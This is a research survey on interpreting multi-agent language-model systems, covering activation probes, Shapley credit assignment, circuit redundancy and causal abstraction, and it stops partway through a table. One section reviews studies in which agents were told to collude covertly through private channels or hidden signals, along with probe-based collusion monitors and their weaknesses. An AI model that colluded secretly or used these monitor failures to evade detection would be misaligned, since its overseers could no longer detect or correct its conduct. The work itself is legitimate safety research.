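The activations of a language model that only observes a game can help predict what the agents playing it will do next. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) used Gemma-2-2B as the observer. Its activations alone predicted decisions with an AUROC of 0.70 in bargaining but only 0.54 in negotiation (chance is 0.5). Adding features of the game raised these to 0.79 and 0.84. This is evidence that information about the agents' decisions can be decoded from the observer's activations, especially in bargaining, but it doesn't show whether the agents use such information, because the observer doesn't play.

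Research on trustworthiness is further from live interaction. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) found that probes could distinguish written narratives that conveyed high trust from those that conveyed low trust. Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, compared the representation of trust in GPT-J-6B with concepts from five theories of human trust. Neither result shows that an agent would rely less on a partner that it represents as untrustworthy. (Probes for secret cooperation among several agents raise a different question, about the right unit of explanation.)

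### Removing a partner's message from the activations

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested how a representation affects a whole game. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Sometimes the agents exchanged a short, non-binding message before each move. Across four models and four games, agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

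For Qwen and Falcon models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers compared activations after messages that stressed mutual benefit with activations after messages that put the sender first. They balanced the comparison so that the partner's previous move couldn't explain the difference. This gave a direction $d$ of length 1 in activation space, which they removed from the activation $h$ at every choice of move:

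$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d.$$

The agents then changed their moves more often. Because the researchers reran each game with the intervention in place, an altered move could affect later messages and moves, as it would in a real system. This is causal evidence that the direction affects the agents' moves during live interaction.

However, the direction represents what the partner wrote, which may differ from what the partner intended. An agent that promised to cooperate while planning to defect would be in the same group as one that meant its promise.

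### Testing for the belief behind the message

To distinguish a representation of A's words from one of A's belief, a researcher needs cases where the two differ. She also has to separate A's belief from the facts, because A may be sincerely mistaken. Suppose A checks invoices and tells B that one is genuine. There are four possibilities:

| Case | The invoice | A's belief | A's message |
|---|---|---|---|
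| Correct report | Genuine | Genuine | "Genuine" |
| Honest mistake | Forged | Genuine | "Genuine" |
| Successful lie | Forged | Forged | "Genuine" |
| Accidentally true report | Genuine | Forged | "Genuine" |

A probe on B that follows A's words would give the same result in all four rows, while one that follows A's belief would change in the last two. If the probe were trained only on correct reports, we couldn't tell which it follows, because all three columns agree in those cases.

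B also needs some evidence that A might be lying. Suppose A believes that half of the invoices are forged, reports 60% of those as genuine anyway, and reports all the others as genuine. Out of 100 invoices, A calls 80 genuine and believes that 50 of them are. If B always takes A at its word, it is right about A's belief in

$$\frac{50}{80}=62.5\%$$

of these cases. Now suppose a shared log shows whether A opened a fraud warning. A opened one for 90% of the invoices it believed forged and 10% of the others, regardless of what it then reported. If B infers a lie whenever it sees a warning in the log, it is right in

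$$\frac{0.9\times30+0.9\times50}{80}=90\%$$

of cases.

Even 90% accuracy from a probe wouldn't show that B represents A's belief, because the probe could be detecting the mention of a warning. A better design would train the probe on stories about other characters' beliefs and apply it to B without further training. The researcher could then move B's activations along the probe's direction and see whether B becomes less willing to pay, as it should if it learned that A believed the invoice was forged.

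The test also requires measuring A's belief from A's own activations, since A's network might have ignored the warning. A general lie detector might not be suitable, because *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats as an open question whether consistent internal mechanisms are active whenever a model lies. *Rift* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. Its activation-based measure perfectly separated lies that models had invented themselves from truthful answers about the same facts. But the comparison covered only 24 facts for one model and 11 for another. The lies came from a bluffing game and the truthful answers from a cooperative one, so the measure may partly have detected the difference in instructions.

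A brief search found no published study that compares B's representation with A's activations when A misstates its belief. The closest is *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which recorded activations from both agents in role-played conversations, such as haggling over a television. For 21 pairings of small Llama and Mistral models, the researchers trained a linear map to predict one agent's activations from its partner's. Predictions were worse when they replaced an agent with a passive reader of the same dialogue, and when they paired activations from turns further apart. Pairings with better predictions tended to do better in the conversations.

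The messages themselves could explain this. Just before A speaks, its activations contain information about what it is going to write, and B then reads those words. The passive reader wasn't told to reply, so its activations may have contained less information about the next message. The score also combines all the conversations without separating sincere messages from misleading ones. The same conversations could support a more direct test. Each character has a goal that its partner can't see, and some have secrets, so researchers know much of what A might conceal and could look for it in B's activations.

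## What are the right units for explaining a group of agents?

If agent B pays a forged invoice, we might explain the payment by a belief feature in B's activations, a sentence in A's message, A's role as the checker, or a plan that the two agents shared. All of these explanations could be correct, but evidence for one may say little about the others. A useful unit should pass three tests. An analyst should be able to find the same unit in another run, change it without changing everything else, and use what she learns about it to predict new cases. Every candidate has trouble with at least one of these:

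| Unit | Finding it again in another run | Changing it alone | Predicting new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature or circuit | Easy for one fixed circuit in the same model, but separate searches may return different circuits | Possible with access to the weights | Good on the task studied, uncertain elsewhere |
| Sentence | Usually only by similar meaning | Possible, though the same content may return later | Better for types of sentence than for single ones |
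| Message | Usually only by similar meaning | Possible, though other agents may repeat it | Depends on the other messages |
| Role | Easy if the instructions define it | Possible by rewriting the instructions | Depends on the model that fills it |
| Agent | Easy if the team is fixed | Possible by removing or replacing it | Good for similar tasks and the same kind of change |
| Subgroup | Difficult if membership changes | Requires changing several agents together | Weak so far for collusion that nobody instructed |
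| Whole-system variable | Easy, by the same formula | Impossible without changing individual agents | Good for the mix of outcomes, poor for a single run |

### Three voters and two random bits

Suppose three agents vote on a payment by majority rule, and all three approve. If any one of them had voted against it, the payment would still have passed by two votes to one. An analyst who tested the agents one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them mattered, although their votes together decided the result.

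A different problem arises if two agents, A and B, each hold a random bit and the system gets a reward only when the bits differ, a rule called parity. Knowing one agent's bit leaves the chance of a reward at 50%, while knowing both reveals the outcome. Forcing A's bit to 1 instead of 0 also leaves the average reward rate unchanged, because the change causes a reward when B holds 0 and prevents one when B holds 1. A therefore has no effect on average, even though flipping its bit while holding B's fixed changes the outcome in every run.

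### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit by considering every subset of agents. Let $v(S)$ be the result when only the agents in $S$ make their contribution. With $n$ agents in the set $N$, the Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

This is the average change the agent makes when it joins, if the agents join one at a time in random order. In the voting example, suppose agents outside $S$ vote against the payment. The second agent to join always creates the majority, and each agent is second in a third of the orders, so each gets a value of $1/3$.

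Shapley values can also divide the credit in the earlier example where a planner and a calendar agent both supplied a deadline. The writer succeeded in 30% of runs without the deadline, 78% with only the calendar agent, and 90% with the planner's message. The planner's Shapley value averages the 0.12 that its message adds when the calendar agent is present with the 0.60 that it adds otherwise:

$$\phi_{\text{planner}}=\frac{0.60+0.12}{2}=0.36,\qquad \phi_{\text{calendar}}=\frac{0.48+0}{2}=0.24.$$

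The two values add up to 0.60, the full effect of knowing the deadline.

For parity, we can let $v(S)$ be the number of bits of information that the agents in $S$ provide about the outcome. Either agent alone provides none and both together provide one bit, so each gets half. But two agents can get half each for other reasons too:

| How A and B contribute | $v$ of A alone | $v$ of B alone | $v$ of both | Loss from removing one | Shapley value of each | $v$ of both minus the two alone |
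|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Redundantly (either is enough) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| By parity (both are needed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |

The Shapley values alone don't tell the analyst whether she can study the agents separately. The last column does, at least for two agents.

Synergy measures make a similar comparison with information. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. A simple measure of synergy is

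$$I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)-\sum_i I(X_i;Y).$$

For parity this is $1-0-0=1$ bit. For the three voters, the value depends on how they vote in other runs, even though the voting rule stays the same. If each approves independently half the time, one vote provides about 0.19 bits, and the synergy is $1-3\times0.19\approx0.43$. If all three always vote alike, each vote provides the whole bit, and the synergy is $1-3=-2$, which indicates redundancy. Agents that share a model are probably closer to the second case, where each vote predicts the outcome perfectly but changing one vote alone doesn't change the outcome.

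Riedl's test for emergent coordination (2025) uses information theory to assess whether a group of language-model agents is more than a collection of individuals. Synergy of this kind can arise without communication. In the parity example, the two agents never exchange a message, and all the synergy comes from the rule that combines their bits.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Redundancy causes a similar problem inside a single network. ACDC, a common method for finding circuits, starts with the whole network and removes connections that barely affect the output. If two connections do the same job, ACDC can remove either one but not both, and a small difference in the data may determine which one stays.

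Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". They made versions of the task with rarer and more common words and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

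The models may have used the same mechanism for rare and common words, even though the circuits for them had different connections. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also improved copying in the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one range found different circuits that performed the same computation.

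Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Earlier experiments had confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this. The tests could still have missed very small differences between rare and common words, or differences in features within a component. The researchers also found that a looser evaluation, which keeps all of a selected component's outgoing connections, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

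Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation for small networks trained on logical functions, and found many circuits per network and several interpretations per circuit. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for single prompts fall into families associated with different prompt templates.

An analyst who compares two agents should therefore expect some meaningless differences. If she extracts from both A and B a circuit for accepting a partner's claim, the two circuits may have different connections even when the agents run on the same weights. A better comparison is to run A's circuit on B's inputs and see whether it still works. If the agents use different models, their connections don't match up, so she has to compare what the circuits do.

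### Removing an agent or replacing its model

An agent is easier to identify than a circuit, but it combines a model with a role, instructions and tools, so there are several ways to change it. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four: removing the agent, asking a language model to imagine that removal, replacing the agent's underlying model, and optimising the agent's prompt. Most of the agent teams it tested used GPT-5.4 and had four to six members.

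Researchers measured how evenly importance was spread across teams of agents on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks based on Minecraft. A score of 0 means that one agent has all the importance, and 1 means that all agents have equal shares. In teams led by an orchestrator, the score was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced the agents' models. Removing an agent measures the importance of its role and model together, while replacing the model leaves the role in place. One interpretation is that a team needs an orchestrator but works about as well with a different model in that role.

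Having a language model predict the effect of the removal took far fewer resources but was unreliable. On PlanCraft, the model was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success when the reduced team actually failed.

The researchers also compared Shapley values with the simpler leave-one-out method, which changes one agent and keeps the rest unchanged. The two methods usually ranked agents similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the intervention. Leave-one-out used between a twelfth and a half of the tokens. On a set of office tasks called WorkBench, where two agents had the same role, the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.50. Leave-one-out assigned almost no importance to most of the agents there, much as in the three-voter example.

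These scores can help predict the effect of a change on new tasks. Lu and colleagues computed them on 100 tasks per benchmark and tested them on 200 others. When they optimised a single agent's prompt, the average success rate was 48.0% if they chose the agent by the leave-one-out effect of prompt optimisation, and 44.2% if they chose it by the effect of removing agents. Choosing by removal may have worked less well because an agent that the team can't do without can still have little room for improvement.

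An agent's importance also depended on which outcome was measured. In a team of medical agents, the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 in one agent at a time. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score for ethical reasoning by 0.06. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered both. They then replaced the models of three agents that seemed to harm ethical reasoning while contributing little to accuracy, and the ethics score rose by four percentage points with no loss of accuracy. Removing three agents instead of replacing their models lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

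### A few numbers for the whole group

At the other extreme, we can ignore individual agents and describe the group with a few averages. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied over 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, that discussed a maths problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent's opinion $o_i$ lies between −1 and 1. The researchers describe the group by its net opinion and its conviction:

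$$n=\frac1N\sum_i o_i,\qquad c=\frac1N\sum_i o_i^2.$$

The second number, conviction ($c$), is necessary because different groups can have the same net opinion ($n$). If half the agents are at 1 and half at −1, then $n=0$ and $c=1$, and the group is polarised. If half are at 0.2 and half at −0.2, $n$ is still 0 but $c=0.04$, and the agents are nearly indifferent. In the experiments, conviction tended to rise as the agents talked, and more groups moved towards consensus.

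To predict these changes, the researchers adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring magnetic atoms align. Let $s_i$ be 1 or −1 depending on which side agent $i$ takes. The probability that it takes the positive side in the next round is

$$P(s_i=1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j K_{ij}\,s_j+g_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning, and $K_{ij}$ is the influence of agent $j$. The fitted influence has one value for agents that the prompt presents as friendly and another for unfriendly ones. For GPT-4o-mini on maths problems, the friendly value is 3.03. An agent with no leaning of its own and one friendly neighbour on the positive side would therefore choose that side with probability $\sigma(3.03)\approx95\%$.

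On new questions, the model predicted agents' next positions with 75% to 86% accuracy, weighted so that agents that kept their position didn't dominate the result. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, accuracy was 86%, compared with 58% for a version that replaced each agent's neighbours with the average of the whole group. The group average therefore loses a lot of information about what individual agents will do.

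Predictions of the mix of outcomes were more accurate. The researchers sorted groups into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it. Simulations that started from the agents' real initial opinions reproduced the share of each type to within about three percentage points on average for maths and five for politics. They overstated how often individual agents changed sides, but these errors mostly cancelled out. Repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often produced different types of outcome, so the mix was more predictable than the outcome of any one run.

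El and colleagues leave intervention tests to future work, and it is unclear what intervening on a group's net opinion would mean. In a group of 32 agents, each with an opinion of 1 or −1, raising the net opinion from 0 to 0.25 would require switching four agents from −1 to 1. The effect on the rest of the group would depend on which four were switched, because well-connected agents could change what the others do and isolated ones would not.

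The fitted influences may also reflect factors that the model leaves out. Agents with the correct answer to a maths problem had more influence on their friendly neighbours, perhaps because they sent better arguments. The model can't show whether this is the reason because it uses only the agents' positions, not the content of their messages.

### Is collusion a property of the group?

Collusion is a good test of a unit between the single agent and the whole system, because it requires at least two agents. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, define it as communication among the members of a subgroup followed by harmful actions. Their stricter definition also requires that the harmful actions wouldn't have happened without the communication, but they don't use this condition in practice because an analyst can't always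 run the counterfactual.

They first published their benchmark, NARCBench, in April 2026 and later revised it. In its main part, four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents have a private channel for planning and instructions to steer the vote secretly. The researchers train a linear probe to separate the activations of colluding and honest agents, which gives each agent a score. They then test five methods for detecting collusion in the group, most of which use these scores. For example, Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, while Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

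The researchers also tested the probes on a card game in which two agents coordinate through covert signals. For each of four open-weight models, the best method separated colluding from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best method after seeing the results, and the test had only 40 runs. No method was best on every task.

Mohsin and Rahman pointed out in a reply, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026), that every colluder in NARCBench had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction. They ran 2,500 committee discussions with Qwen3-14B and added agents that received the same instruction but refused. These agents' prompts also stated that they had decided not to go along. A probe trained with the NARCBench method had an AUROC of 0.46 for separating colluders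 from refusers, about chance.

They then trained two other probes, one with refusers among its honest examples and one on agents that all received the same instruction and were free to join or refuse. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Comparison | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
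| Free agents that joined and those that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

For the second row, the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The first probe's fall from 1.00 to 0.61 suggests that it mostly detected the deleted text, though the deletion also gave both probes unfamiliar inputs, which could explain part of the fall. On a code-review task and with two other models, the first probe kept more of its accuracy (0.75 to 0.80). The second probe's score of 0.73 is evidence that the activations also reflect an agent's decision. This probe would be a weak monitor, because even the best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts with false alarms in 1% of honest discussions.

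Two further experiments give some reason to doubt that the first probe detects only an instruction. In one, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned agents on colluders' replies, so that no prompt mentioned collusion. The probe distinguished these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies (AUROC 0.995), though it may have detected some other trace of the training text. In the other, they removed the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the agents wrote. This lowered the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probe detects an active goal that the agent hasn't refused.

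An instruction, a goal and a decision are properties of one agent. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, the probe detected a "colluder" with no partners every time. Deception Split has a similar weakness. It equals 2 if the four scores are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and also if they are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so one suspicious agent can produce the same value as two.

Identifying the members of a subgroup doesn't solve this problem. Mohsin and Rahman searched over coalitions of every size. A group of eight has 254 possible coalitions of one to seven members, but the search only has to check the highest-scoring agents at each size, which leaves seven candidates. It identified the colluders exactly before the vote, without being given their number. But according to Mohsin and Rahman, this result mostly shows which agents received the instruction.

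A test for a group-level property would need cases where the agents look normal separately but unusual together. Suppose each agent's score is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that honest agents' scores are independent while two colluders' scores always match. No threshold on one agent's score could detect the collusion, but the product of the two scores averages 0 for honest agents and 1 for colluders. One of NARCBench's methods compares agents directly, using the average similarity between their activation vectors instead of their scores. Unusual similarity could still come from shared instructions, so the test would also need a control group of agents that received the same instructions but refused to collude.

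The probes' predictions are also weakest where nobody has told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues found that probes transferred only partially to environments where collusion emerged without instructions. On a different set of such cases, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because the agents colluded openly.

### Does the question determine the unit?

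Lu and colleagues define an agent's importance relative to a particular intervention and outcome, and the same reasoning applies to other units. Someone deciding which agent to upgrade needs to know the effects of upgrading agents, while someone studying how often groups become polarised may need only a model of the group's opinions, and a circuit in one agent would add little. On this view, there is no single correct unit, and because these systems are layered, several explanations are useful at once.

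The opposing view is that a mechanism consists of parts that persist. If the parts change whenever the analyst repeats the search or asks a different question, she may be able to make useful predictions, but she hasn't learned how the system works. A circuit or coalition that she can identify in only one run can't explain why the same failure keeps happening.

The copying experiments support a weaker version of this requirement. The connections varied between searches, but the computation they performed was stable, so an analyst who insisted on identical connections would have missed a real mechanism. In a group of agents, stability might mean that a checking step recurs in every run, even if a different agent performs it each time.

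Letting the question determine the unit also risks finding one that fits by chance, because there are so many possible units. A group of 32 agents has about 4.3 billion subgroups of two or more. Suppose the agents vote at random, the outcome is unrelated to their votes, and the analyst looks for a subgroup whose vote parity predicts the outcome. Each subgroup has a 1 in $2^{20}$ chance of matching the outcome in every one of 20 runs, so about 4,000 subgroups would appear to predict it perfectly. After another 20 runs, the expected number still matching would be about 0.004.

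## How can a high-level description of a multi-agent system be tested?

A short account of a whole system, such as "the majority decides", can fit every log and still be wrong about how the system works. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an account is right. The analyst writes the account as a small causal model $H$ and chooses a map $\tau$ that translates each state of the real system $S$ into values of $H$'s variables. The account is correct if intervening on the system and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the small model:

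$$\tau\big(S(\mathrm{do}(\mu))\big)=H\big(\mathrm{do}(\omega(\mu))\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is an intervention on the system and $\omega(\mu)$ is its translation. In the constructive version of the theory, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups don't overlap. The map must also be surjective, meaning every value of a high-level variable corresponds to some state of the system. Low-level variables outside all the groups are supposed to have no effect.

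According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues was the first to use causal abstraction to interpret AI models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later described activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse features and steering in the same terms.

### Three reviewers and a chair

Suppose three agents review a paper, and each sends "approve" or "reject" to a fourth agent, the chair. According to the proposed description, the majority decides, but the chair actually accepts only if reviewers 1 and 2 both approve. The reviewers have always agreed, so the logs contain only two of the eight possible vote patterns.

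| Reviewers who approve | Verdict by majority | Chair's actual verdict | Found in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | Accept | Accept | No |
| 1 and 3 | Accept | Reject | No |
| 2 and 3 | Accept | Reject | No |
| Only one (three patterns) | Reject | Reject | No |
| None | Reject | Reject | Yes |

Of the $2^8=256$ rules for turning three votes into a verdict, 64 fit these logs. More logs of the same kind would not rule out any of the 64.

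A high-level description can be tested with an interchange intervention. The analyst takes the value of one variable from a source run, puts it into a base run, and lets the rest of the base run proceed from there. In the reviewing example, the base run is one in which all three reviewers approved, and the analyst replaces reviewer 1's message with a rejection from another run. Two approvals remain, so the account in which the chair follows the majority predicts acceptance, but the chair rejects the paper. Inside a neural network, the same operation is called activation patching, except that here the high-level model is also used to predict the result in advance.

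Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the system's output matches the prediction. Over the eight vote patterns, the majority account scores 6/8, or 75%. The score depends heavily on the choice of swaps, however. Suppose half of all papers get three approvals, and the analyst picks two runs at random and swaps one reviewer's message. In half of the pairs the votes are the same in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and the prediction is right. In the other half it is right in four of six cases, which gives

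$$\frac12\times1+\frac12\times\frac46\approx83\%.$$

### What a perfect score can miss

Suppose the analyst corrects the description to "reviewers 1 and 2 must both approve", and it passes on all eight patterns. The chair also reads a shared file that lists the places left in the programme, and it rejects every paper when none are left. If places remained during every test, the description has an IIA of 100% but will fail when the programme fills up. Leaving the file out of the description assumes that the file doesn't matter, and the analyst can only check this by changing the file.

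*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 30 measures of whether an explanation is valid. It uses ten simulated systems with known high-level explanations, such as a gas law for moving particles and logic gates for the transistors of an old microprocessor, along with false versions of those explanations. Only causal measures reliably separated the true explanations from the false ones, and only if they also disturbed the variables that the explanation left out.

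In six further experiments with subtle errors, IIA detected the error in only two. One reason it missed the others is that it checks only the final output. If the description includes a tally that the chair makes before its verdict, a perfect IIA score doesn't show that the tally is right. The researchers' own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six errors. It averages the mismatch over interventions on one or several variables at a time, including the omitted ones.

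For most of their systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an error. The number of interventions needed is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the share of cases the error affects. The majority account is wrong on a quarter of the vote patterns, so testing 11 random patterns would have about a 96% chance of exposing it. With ten reviewers and an error on only one of the 1,024 patterns, the analyst would need to test about 3,100 random patterns for a 95% chance of finding the error.

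### Random verdicts, tools and memory

Suppose the chair accepts with probability 0.9 when reviewers 1 and 2 both approve, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. A description with exactly these probabilities is correct. But if the analyst draws one verdict from the description and compares it with one run of the system, the two will agree only

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$$

of the time. For a random system, the two sides of the condition have to match as distributions:

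$$p\big(\tau(S)\mid\mathrm{do}(\mu)\big)=p\big(H\mid\mathrm{do}(\omega(\mu))\big).$$

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a condition of this kind for groups of agents, and *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) uses a variety of causal abstraction to define when a language model simulates a fair coin toss. Testing the condition requires repeated runs. If the description gives the chair a 0.85 chance of accepting when the true chance is 0.9, reducing the standard error to half the difference takes about 140 runs of that vote pattern. A stricter test would match individual runs, but, like counterfactuals with shared noise, it would require a rule for pairing the system's random draws with the description's. Méloux and colleagues leave this case to future work.

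Shared memory can make a correct description appear false. Suppose reviewer 1 also saves its vote in a file, and the chair uses the file when it differs from the message. Swapping only the message would then have no effect. The low-level group for "reviewer 1's vote" must include both the message and the file entry, and the analyst must swap them together.

As with resampling, everything after the swap has to run again. The new run may have a different number of calls, so a variable such as "the seventh message" may not have a meaning in every run, whereas "reviewer 1's final vote" still does.

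### Why swap messages?

Messages between agents are convenient places to intervene because the log already separates them. An analyst can copy a message from one run to another without access to the weights, whereas swapping a belief inside a network requires first finding the activations that encode it. Zhang and Emu swapped latent messages at the same kind of boundary.

Treating each agent as a closed box can make competing explanations hard to tell apart, though. The chair might favour reviewers 1 and 2 because its instructions call them senior, or because it reads their messages first. If the messages always arrive in the same order, both explanations predict the same verdicts for all eight vote patterns. Shuffling the order would distinguish them, but the analyst has to think of it. Looking inside the chair might suggest this test, for example if the attention heads that affect the verdict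 respond to a message's position instead of its author.

Swaps also support predictions only for messages similar to the ones tested. Researchers who know the circuit might be able to predict what the chair would do with a fourth reviewer or a review in another language.

### Can any description be made to pass?

The main objection to causal abstraction concerns the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limits on the map, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any neural network that meets five conditions:

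1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
2. Every layer preserves complete information about the input.
3. Some activation in every layer leads to each possible output.
4. The network's neurons can be divided into groups that follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers deterministic models without loops. It holds because a sufficiently flexible map can recover the complete inputs of both runs from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

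In practice, the fifth condition was not necessary. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, this algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia language models with random, untrained weights.

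The false claim that the chair follows the majority can be made to pass every test in a similar way. Suppose the analyst counts reviewer 3's vote as a rejection whatever reviewer 3 writes. A majority then requires approval from both other reviewers, which is the chair's real rule. The definition rules out this particular mapping because the map must be surjective, so at least one state must count as an "approve" vote from reviewer 3.

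Another problem is that several descriptions may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) also found that several algorithms could be causally aligned with the same small network, and that one algorithm could be aligned with different subspaces of it. The descriptions that pass all agree on the effects of the interventions tested, so having several matters less to someone who only wants to predict such effects than to someone who wants to know which steps the network carries out.

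### Limits on the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's ability, while the IIA of the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This favours linear maps, but the researchers say they can't justify the preference formally, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly.

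Linear maps can also produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine one takes a plural verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A model has one direction in its activations that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that pushes the verb towards the plural. A linear map can join them so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb, although the model never connects the two directions in normal use. The map needed only slightly more freedom than a rotation. *Parasite Features* also proves a similar result for pure rotations, under stricter assumptions.

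Another case is more worrying because the proposed feature was plausible. A swap could apparently switch off the carried 1 in $27+64$, so that Llama 3.1 8B answered 81 instead of 91. But removing the two-dimensional subspace involved lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The subspace could control the answer even though the model seemed hardly to rely on it. The small drop isn't conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for a removed part. It would therefore help to follow any swap test by removing the supposed variable and checking whether the behaviour suffers.

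Testing on held-out names, tasks and interventions also removes many false matches, because a map that merely memorises its examples should fail on new ones. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from its training data. Such tests wouldn't necessarily expose the feature in the addition task, which worked on a held-out test set.

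Requiring a description to be simple rules out those that are correct but useless. A table with one row per vote pattern always passes, but it needs 1,024 rows for ten reviewers. The rule "reviewers 1 and 2 must both approve" stays the same length however many reviewers there are. The complexity of the map from the system to the description must count too, or the analyst could move the table into the map. Researchers who train probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their causal abstraction error doesn't exclude contrived maps.

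### Does it help that people can read the messages?

The objection is much weaker for one-word messages. If each reviewer's vote depends only on that reviewer's word, a surjective map can only read the word normally or reverse it. Reversing votes rearranges the eight patterns, but four of them always have a majority for acceptance. The chair accepts on only two, so no permitted map can make the majority account fit.

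With longer messages, the analyst regains some freedom in choosing how to map messages to votes. The analyst could count reviewer 3 as approving only if its message contains the phrase "without any reservation whatsoever", which reviewer 3 never uses. This map is surjective over all possible texts, but it counts reviewer 3 as rejecting on every message in the experiment, and the majority account passes again. Other people can easily see that this reading is absurd, which is an advantage over a nonlinear function of activations. To exclude it formally, the analyst can fix the reading rule before the test, have independent readers apply it, and require that each possible vote occur in the test set under that rule.

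A sensible reading of a message may not match how the receiving agent treats it. The chair might respond differently to a firm approval than to a hesitant one, or respond to a phrase that people would overlook. Swapping one approval for another tests this, because the chair's verdicts should not change if the description is correct.

These advantages apply only to variables that appear in messages. If the description also includes the claim that the chair distrusts reviewer 3, the analyst has to find distrust in the chair's activations, and the original objection applies in full.

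### Tests on groups of agents

A brief search found no published study that tests a causal abstraction of language-model agents by swapping their text messages. The closest work uses simulated voters or agents that exchange vectors.

Jørgensen and colleagues ask when a group behaves like a single agent with its own goal. One of their examples shows that sharing a goal isn't enough. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each gets a reward of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can also settle on 0, because neither gains by changing its choice alone, and in that case describing them as one agent gives the wrong prediction.

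The researchers tested high-level descriptions on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. The interventions changed citizens' preferences, as a tax might. In the high-level model, each country is one agent. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the five countries, and the researchers tested it on 500 new interventions. The baseline in the table always predicts the outcome that would occur without an intervention.

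| Voting rule | Prediction error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
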